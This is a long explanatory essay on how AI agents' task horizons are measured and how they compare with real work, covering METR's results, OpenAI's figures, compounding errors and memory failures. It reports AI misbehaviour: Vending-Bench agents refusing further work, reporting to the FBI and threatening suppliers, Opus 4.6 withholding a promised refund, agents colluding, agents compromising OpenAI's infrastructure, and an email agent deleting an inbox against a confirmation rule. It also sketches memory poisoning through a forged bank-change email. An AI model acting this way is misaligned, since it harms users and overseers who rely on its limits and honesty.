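Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, because it can again test strong models on work that they fail. METR still needs to know how long each task takes a human, and a longer task gives an agent more opportunities to cheat.

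### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 to test whether the two jumps represent equal progress.

METR's formula builds the assumption in, because it has difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that could bend but never fall:

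ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The curve f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and it is the same for every model. If f were a straight line, the formula would be the same as METR's, except that it uses a single slope β for all models. The fuller version of the formula also lets difficulty vary among tasks of the same length and accounts for repeated runs tending to have the same result.

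To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they split the task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups, predicted the models' success on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. They compared the flexible curves with a version of METR's formula that uses one shared slope. Alexander Barry had examined that version for METR in March 2026, and it predicted better than the original. The flexible curves did better than the shared-slope version on all 12 accuracy measures they calculated.

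The curve f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

The improvement in accuracy came largely from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, METR's formula and the flexible curves gave almost the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

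Extending the line to tasks longer than any in the data is risky because difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its ability keeps rising at a steady rate. If the relationship holds, the horizon will keep doubling at regular intervals. But if tasks of 16 to 128 hours are all about equally hard for an AI, as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were, a small gain in ability could produce an eightfold jump in the horizon, which would greatly overstate the progress made. Difficulty could also rise more steeply in that range, perhaps because longer projects involve decisions that shorter ones don't. Then the same gain would add only a few hours, and progress would appear to have stalled.

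A good fit to the existing tasks can't rule out either case, because it doesn't show how hard longer tasks are. Fitting another straight line to the new data wouldn't reveal the bend. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans and checking whether the relationship holds, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

They also plotted each model's estimated ability, the α in the formula, instead of a horizon in hours. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. METR's published horizons were closer to these abilities than to the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own, more accurate curves. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how much models have improved relative to one another than of how many hours of human work they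 can replace.

This leaves the evidence for rapid and steady improvement largely intact. But a forecast that agents will handle month-long tasks by a certain date also depends on the assumption that month-long tasks are harder than day-long ones by the amount METR's line implies. TH2 makes it possible to test part of that assumption if METR can time people on enough of the new tasks.

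## Do measured task horizons hold on real work?

Measured task horizons can't be applied directly to real work. When OpenAI's researchers give coding agents a task that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete it alone less than half the time, whereas METR estimates from its tests that leading models have 50% horizons of roughly 12 hours or more. Part of the gap exists because METR and the companies measure time and success differently, and people disagree about how much would remain if they measured the same way.

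### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents in their daily work. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need, and an AI system judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and left out any point on its main chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

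In OpenAI's September figures, success rates generally rose between January and July, but people helped with some of the successful tasks, including over half of those lasting four to eight hours. For example, if an agent spends an hour looking for a fault on the wrong machine and finds it after a researcher points to the right one, that can count as a success. An agent in METR's tests would get no such hint.

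OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The time bands are again based on estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI had also changed its method since September, so the two sets of figures can't be read as a single trend.

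The October rates are low compared with METR's results. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released almost a year earlier, predicts success rates of about 58% and 48% for tasks in the middle of these two bands.

Success varies widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's post with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may overlap with the narrower ones.

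| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

These rates don't account for differences in task length. If monitoring jobs are mostly short and serving-code jobs take days, length could explain part of the difference in rates.

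### Naam's 9 and 16 minutes

In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used such data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that popular forecasts badly overestimate what agents can do. He reports that Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though only for one period. By his reading, agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, compared with 16 minutes for agents at OpenAI.

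Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes because some failures may not be the model's fault. A researcher may have asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool the agent relied on may have broken. Naam describes no such adjustment to the Google figure.

Naam compares both figures with the horizons he would expect from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five index points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, the expected horizon is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google:

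16 minutes × 33 ≈ 9 hours

9 minutes × 41 ≈ 6 hours

METR didn't measure either of these longer horizons. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Against 4 hours, the gaps would be about 15-fold and 27-fold. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview comes from a different company, but it shows that part of Naam's multiple depends on extending a rule of thumb.

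Naam also compares the real-work figures with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project. He finds that it overestimates real-world task lengths more than a hundredfold. However, the project's forecasters had warned that benchmark times and real times could differ, and they have since revised their forecasts.

### What could explain the size of the gap

METR times people who are new to each project. Someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's time estimates assume that familiarity, a task it counts as 16 minutes could take 160 minutes by METR's measure. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would then shrink to about threefold and fourfold. But ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying whether that person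 knows the project.

METR's horizons are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, widening the gap.

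Impossible requests can have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. Take METR's curve for Opus 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and suppose that 15% of requests fail no matter how good the agent is. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent now has to succeed on 94% of the rest:

0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

On the same curve, the model reaches 94% success only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. The 80% horizon has fallen roughly tenfold, while the 50% horizon has fallen only from 289 minutes to about 157. If 20% of requests were impossible, no real agent would have an 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says his overall conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. But a small error in the assumed share of impossible requests could greatly change his 16-minute estimate.

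Human help also makes the comparison harder. If a researcher gives an agent a hint to save ten minutes, the task no longer counts as done alone, which understates the agent's ability if it would have finished anyway. Missed mistakes can overstate that ability. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix, and an automated judge may miss them.

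The choice of tasks could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers may do the easy jobs themselves and give agents the bugs that nobody has been able to fix, which would make agents look worse than they are. They may also avoid giving agents work they expect them to do badly, which would make agents look better.

Even a real gap of 30 or 40 times between two kinds of work wouldn't be unusual. METR found that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It also notes that the measure doesn't suit every set of tasks. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should roughly reflect the hours required.

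A large multiple may also correspond to a modest difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Both of Naam's figures fall in that range. If real tasks behave the same way, a small improvement in ability could raise an agent's time horizon from nine minutes to half an hour.

Together, these differences could explain most of the gap only if nearly all of them favour the agents. More likely, a substantial part of the gap is real, and agents are much less reliable on requests from colleagues than on tasks that METR has written and tested.

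### Is the gap growing?

Naam also claims that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Google's chart can't show whether the gap is widening because it covers only one period.

OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. Agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 13% in March. In March, they had completed 23% of tasks half as long, so at success rates around these levels, the length of task they could do more than doubled in seven months.

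METR's formula can turn the same four percentages into horizons, if the two bands stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range METR has found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. These estimates are crude, since each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in either band. (The October value matches Naam's 16 minutes only by coincidence, because his includes an upward adjustment.) Still, they show that the answer may depend heavily on which success rate one chooses.

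Several explanations for the size of the gap don't explain slower growth. An expert's constant speed advantage leaves the growth rate unchanged, as does a constant error in METR's timings. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though METR may have timed stronger people on its harder tasks, which could change the trend. A constant share of impossible requests doesn't slow growth either, provided the curve keeps its slope.

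Only something that changed over the period can explain the slower growth. Researchers may have responded to better agents by giving them harder problems that would still take a person the same number of hours. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

But that change could equally have exaggerated progress. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers used agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, which both have high success rates. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring runs and writing serving code. If monitoring went from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% even if the agents did not improve.

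The months Naam chose were also unusual. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. From 7 August, staff could run the new Astra model only in more secure environments. These restrictions may have made some tasks harder for agents to complete and forced some researchers to use weaker models.

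The benchmarks may also over-represent tasks on which progress is fast. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so it tends to leave out work on which progress is slow. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

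This also limits what METR's most discussed finding of November can show about real work. On 5 November, METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that estimate relies on scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The pace of progress on such tests could double while agents improved more slowly at the messier requests in OpenAI's data.

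The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts after the METR report but before Naam's post. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that its move towards earlier dates is in the right direction, but he still puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%. Naam's evidence matters for such forecasts because they assume that success on tests will carry over to research. So far, he has made a stronger case that the gap between test results and real work is large than that it is widening.

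### METR's tests of judgement

On the day Naam published, METR released results on work that a computer can't easily score. An agent trying to speed up a program can time it, change something and time it again, but an agent choosing a research direction may not find out for months whether it chose well.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind because automating AI research would require them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Besides working code, a good design needs to measure an ability that matters, and a model shouldn't be able to get a high score by some shortcut.

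METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account. According to the same summary, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Both statements can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being one METR would use. METR's own rating is the better guide, and it suggests that models have clearly improved but are still barely adequate.

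In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September, before its release. One was a similar exercise that used a set of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Another was a limited version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time provides feedback in that task, while philosophical arguments have no comparable measure.

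Scoring an argument may take only a few minutes, so a model's weakness there has little to do with how long it can keep working. Trends on such tasks are also hard to establish, because experts can disagree about which argument is better and their standards may shift from one year to the next. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects this to remain difficult. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

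### Which work to leave to an agent

OpenAI's results favour using unattended agents for monitoring, where the agent watches for known signs of trouble and a person can quickly confirm an alarm. But even a monitoring agent with a 79% success rate would fail about six times a month if it ran every night, so its owner would need another way to notice missed alarms.

Longer jobs can be worth delegating at much lower success rates if the results are quick to check. Suppose a team leaves ten six-hour programming tasks to agents overnight. At a 35% success rate, the agents complete three or four of them, saving about 21 hours of human work. If good tests let someone check each result in 15 minutes, checking all ten takes two and a half hours. If the mistakes are subtle and each check takes two hours, checking takes 20 hours, and the team saves only about one hour overall.

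OpenAI's researchers evidently find it worthwhile to delegate work to agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey, employees said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The choices were hypothetical, but people seldom value a tool so highly if checking its work takes as long as doing it themselves.

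Launching a large training run is a poor task for an unattended agent, because a wrong setting can waste expensive computing time before anyone notices. Designing tests for AI systems is also a poor fit, because an expert has to think through each design to judge whether it measures the right thing. An agent that produces fifty designs overnight mostly adds to the expert's review work.

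## Why do agents fail on long runs?

The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a formula. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human task time, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any minute:

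success rate = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the same as the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord's formula suits work with many parts that must all succeed. He adds that if the formula fits the data, agents are probably not very good at recovering from mistakes.

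### Is the failure rate really constant?

The formula also predicts the 80% horizon, which should be 0.322 times the half-life. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, so its 80% horizon should have been:

0.322 × 289 ≈ 93 minutes

METR estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, so the model failed at short tasks much more often than Ord's formula predicts. The mismatch was smaller when Ord proposed the formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in his data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's formula makes them about three times shorter.

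One possible reason is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by refitting METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

This is Ord's formula when k = 1, and when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. Because of these results, Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With k = 0.6, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's estimate but still too long.

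But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task never changes. Suppose 30% of tasks at every length are hard, and the agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on them. The other 70% are easy, and the agent's half-life on those is 10 hours.

| Time a person needs | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
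| 27 minutes | 39% | 97% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | Almost 0% | 72% | 50% |

This invented mix reproduces both of Opus 4.5's horizons. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones keep it higher at long lengths. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a mix of constant failure rates can produce METR's curve if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, with a ratio of less than a tenth. But the same curve could also come from tasks on which the agent becomes more likely to fail as it goes on.

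Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, it is as likely to succeed in two separate runs as in one run of a similar task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, the agent is more likely to succeed in the long run than in both short ones, and if the rate rises, it is less likely to.

By this test, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate, and the five strongest models in METR's original data showed signs of a rising one. But in the newer data, those signs disappear when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. The test also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder minute for minute, an agent's rate could rise even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works.

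The disagreement matters in practice for agents that must almost never fail. Hamilton's curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. METR's data therefore can't establish how long a task can be before an agent's reliability drops below 99%.

### What checkpoints can do

Ord's formula is still useful for working out how much an agent gains from checking its work along the way. Take an agent with a half-life of two hours and a job that would take a person eight:

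2^(−8 / 2) = 1/16 ≈ 6%

If the job is divided into sixteen half-hour steps, the agent completes each step 84% of the time, but its chance of completing all sixteen in a row is still 6%. Dividing the work helps only if something checks each step, so that after a failure the agent can go back to the last good version and try the step again.

Suppose the checks catch every failure and the agent may retry each step once. It now fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.159² of the time, or about 2.5%. Its chance of finishing the job is:

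(1 − 0.159²)^16 ≈ 66%

With two retries per step, it becomes:

(1 − 0.159³)^16 ≈ 94%

This adds only about three half-hour steps on average. The agent is no better at any individual step, but when it makes a mistake, it now loses half an hour of work instead of the whole job.

The improvement depends on finding the mistakes. If a check passes a faulty step, the agent has no reason to retry it and builds the rest of the job on top of the fault. The chance of a fully correct job then drops quickly:

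| Share of failures that checks catch | One retry | Two retries | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 53% | 71% | 74% |
| 50% | 21% | 23% | 24% |
| None | 6% | 6% | 6% |

If the checks miss one failure in ten, even unlimited retries can't raise success above 74%, because retrying can't fix a fault that goes unnoticed. In an average job, the agent fails about two and a half steps on the first attempt, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one fault gets through. A team in this position would gain more from better tests than from letting the agent run for longer.

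The calculation also overstates how often each step succeeds. For tasks a quarter as long as Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 84%, but METR's curve gives about 69%. At 69% per step, an agent with perfect checks and up to two retries per step would complete the eight-hour job 62% of the time.

Retries also help less if they fail for the same reason as the first attempt, and Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest they often will. After a second failure, it may be better to ask a person for help.

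Some steps can't be undone and tried again. An agent can restore yesterday's version of a program, but it can't take back an email it sent to a customer by mistake. Such steps have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Ord's formula treats each stretch of work as independent, but an agent sees its earlier work when it decides what to do next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

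One experiment gave a model a task that required almost no skill. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. It didn't have to plan, and it was given all the information it needed.

Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. These models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

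Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation got longer. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline had to come from the length of the conversation. They then inserted wrong answers at different rates and measured accuracy at turn 100.

The models made more errors when the history contained more errors. Very large models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but even they did worse when it contained mistakes. This is probably because language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

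Letting the model reason before each answer removed this effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that didn't reason, deleting old turns from the history also reduced the effect, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully remove it.

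Reasoning also allowed models to do many more additions in one go. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even very large models couldn't get past six.

Small improvements at each step can thus produce large gains over a long task. If a model is equally accurate at every step and can't correct itself, the number of steps it can complete half the time is:

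H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where p is its accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9%, it is 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial.

Errors are harder to recover from in real work than in adding numbers. A reasoning model can ignore an old total and add up the words again, but a coding agent has to deal with a faulty function if the rest of its program depends on it. Sinha and colleagues also found that earlier errors led to later ones in more realistic agent tests, such as online shopping.

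*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a newer study of agents that make business decisions, also found that the failure rate rises during a run. Performance can collapse within sixteen steps when the agent directs itself. From an average reliability of 61% per step, the study projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step ones. Those projections are hard to reconcile with the per-step figure, because eight independent steps at 61% each would all succeed only about 2% of the time. The observed decline is better evidence than the projections, and the study's advice to measure reliability on one's own tasks is sound whether or not the projections are right.

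A failure rate that rises within runs doesn't contradict Hamilton's curve, because the curve compares different tasks. As in the example of easy and hard tasks, combining tasks can hide how the failure rate changes during each one.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a longer and messier job, running a simulated vending machine. The paper is by the founders of Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, emails suppliers to order stock, sets prices and has a helper fill the machine. Each task is easy, but a typical run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

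Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 in cash and stock at the end. A person who tried the job once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run and ended with $476, less than it started with.

The trouble in that run began when the agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email. The goods hadn't arrived yet, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited a few hours, but it decided that the business was failing and announced that it had closed. When the $2 fee continued, the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as cybercrime, then refused to do any more work.

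Other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. In one run, o3-mini spent its last 1,300 or so messages describing the tools it meant to use without using them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier legal threats with deadlines as short as one second.

Running out of memory doesn't explain these failures. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, although they could save notes. If this limit were the cause, they should have stopped selling soon after reaching it. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory would have filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse.

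In Backlund and Petersson's transcripts, the failures seem to start instead with a small, recoverable mistake that the agent never questioned. The agent treated the supposed failure as fact in each later message and sent urgent emails about a problem that didn't exist. Sinha and colleagues produced a similar effect by inserting wrong answers into a model's history, but nobody rewrote the vending agents' histories to test the cause. At least one agent recovered. After hundreds of unproductive messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed the date on an old delivery email, realised that the goods had arrived and began selling again.

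Later models have done much better on a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a year-long simulation with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but it was competing with two rival agents, which makes that figure hard to compare with the earlier ones.

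The best models can now keep a simulated business going for a year. The published balances are a weaker guide to how often an agent still goes badly wrong, because an average over five runs can hide one collapse. An agent can also behave badly without lowering its balance. Opus 4.6, for example, saved money by promising a customer a refund and not paying it.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, notes that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It therefore also measures how well the agent operates each site and how its performance changes over time. These measures can show problems that the final result hides, such as a machine that makes money over the year but stands empty for three weeks.

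### When stored information causes the failure

An always-on agent can also fail because of something it saved weeks earlier. Ding and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

An agent can fail by acting on a memory that was once true but is now out of date. Suppose an agent notes that Maria is a company's accountant and sends her the payroll file every month. Maria leaves in June, but the note has no expiry date, so the agent sends the July file to her old address. It reports success because it did what the note said.

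A poisoned memory was false or malicious from the start. An attacker could email the same agent a fake notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. If the agent saves the new account number, the theft may not happen until the supplier's next invoice arrives a month later. Because that invoice is genuine and the fake notice is a month old, someone who inspected only that day's messages would find nothing wrong.

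Condensing memories can also remove a detail the agent needs later, such as the order number for a refund. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary missing such a detail can still do well on tests of general recall. Irrelevant memories can do harm too, by crowding out current evidence.

These problems help explain why a memory system can be worse than none. Ding and colleagues' survey reports that a simple baseline can beat a memory system. In the test cited by Bronsdon, an agent with no memory outscored one that could only add to its memory once facts had changed. An agent without notes has to look up the accountant's address every month, which is slower but gets the current address.

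For a developer, the useful comparison is therefore between an agent with memory and one that starts afresh and looks things up. Memory should help most with information that rarely changes or that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as a user's reasons for rejecting a plan. When another system keeps a fact up to date, the agent can save where to find it instead of the fact itself.

Checkpoints offer limited protection here because a check can miss an error if it relies on wrong information. For example, a test that compares the payroll recipient with the agent's own notes will accept Maria's old address, because the notes list the same address.

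### The inbox that an agent deleted

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes the best-known failure of this kind. Summer Yue, a safety and alignment researcher at Meta, set up OpenClaw on a Mac mini to manage her email and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. It had worked in a test inbox for weeks. In her real inbox, it lost her original instruction and deleted everything, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

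Goldman doesn't report how the instruction was lost, but compaction is one plausible cause. If the real inbox held far more mail than the test one, it would have filled the context window sooner, and a summary could easily have kept the goal of tidying the inbox but dropped the rule about asking first.

Weeks of successful tests can miss a fault like this. Suppose that each compaction preserves the rule 98% of the time. After 34 compactions, there is about an even chance that the rule is gone:

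0.98^34 ≈ 50%

Compaction caused the failure. If the test inbox was too small to trigger it, Yue could have tested the agent there for a year without seeing the problem, and the long test would have made the agent look reliable.

Retries wouldn't have helped either. The mail service presumably accepted each deletion without an error, so every step would have looked successful. The deletions were wrong only because they broke a rule, and an agent that had lost that rule had no reason to check for it.

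Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but the arrangement relied on the agent to remember its own limits. Keeping the rule in a file that the agent reread before every action would have made it harder to lose, though the agent could still have ignored it. Withholding permission to delete would have been a stronger safeguard. The agent could have moved unwanted messages to a separate folder, where the mail software would have kept them until Yue approved the deletion. If the agent had then forgotten to ask, messages would have been misfiled but not deleted.

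## How soon will agents that carry state from task to task be the norm?

Most leading assistants already offer some memory across tasks, so by that measure agents that carry state are the norm today. By other measures, that may be years away, or there are no figures to judge by. Growth in the length of tasks agents can complete isn't enough to predict when they will routinely carry state between tasks, because an agent can get better at long tasks without keeping anything after they end.

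### From longer tasks to continuity

The trend in task horizons might seem to imply that agents with long memories will become normal. If agents can soon do work that takes a person a month, then on this reasoning they will have to remember what they did weeks earlier.

This argument only requires memory that lasts as long as the task. Suppose an insurer has an agent rewrite an old claims program in a modern programming language, a job that would take an engineer a month. Once the insurer accepts the new program, the operator deletes the agent's files, and the agent starts its next job with no memory of earlier work. By contrast, a medication helper spends only five minutes each evening asking its owner about side effects, but after three years its notes may be the most useful thing about it.

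Zhu and Cai treat persistence as separate from competence. They observe that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task or access to a more consequential environment, and that none of these changes implies the others. They add that a longer task horizon doesn't show how long an agent can safely be left unattended.

Longer work does still favour continuity, for practical reasons. One is the cost of explaining things again. Much office work depends on knowing the customers, the files and what the team tried last year. Suppose a manager gives an agent one substantial job a week, 48 weeks a year, and briefing it takes 40 minutes each time. If memory cuts the briefing to 10 minutes, the manager saves 24 hours a year:

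48 × (40 − 10) minutes = 1,440 minutes = 24 hours

Shivam lists this saving among the attractions of OpenAI's Dots. The saving depends on how many related jobs a person delegates and how long each one is. Someone who hands over twenty small jobs a day may gain more from memory than someone who hands over one enormous job a year. Length matters because longer jobs usually require more background. An agent can correct a typo without knowing anything about the company, but it needs that knowledge to redesign the company's pricing.

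An agent that starts each task afresh would get much of the same saving from a good handbook. But the agent itself will often be able to write that handbook with the least effort, because it has just done the work and knows what it had to look up. Once it starts updating the handbook for its own later use, it has cross-task continuity.

Long jobs also leave commitments behind. An agent that spends three weeks organising a conference may finish with a speaker still waiting to be reimbursed for travel, a disputed hotel bill and a sponsor who was promised first refusal next year. Someone has to keep track of these after the conference ends, and the agent that made the promises is an obvious candidate. This applies mainly to work that involves other people, since a month spent on a mathematical proof may leave no commitments.

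Finally, employers mostly fill roles, which have no set end date. An agent that handles ten-minute tasks can help a bookkeeper. If it could reliably close a month's accounts, a company might give it much of the bookkeeper's role, including next month's accounts. But a role also involves deciding what needs doing, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at judgement than at coding in METR's November tests.

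Anthropic attributes the recent resurgence of always-on agents to falling costs and better judgement, particularly about what users want and when to check in with them. Anthropic sells such agents, but its explanation is plausible. Both improvements would help the five-minute medication helper as much as an agent on a month-long project.

### Drexler's bounded services

The best-known case against expecting persistent agents is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019, before today's agents existed. Drexler argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, returns a text and stops. Together, the services could be as capable as any imagined superintelligence, because some of them would develop new services.

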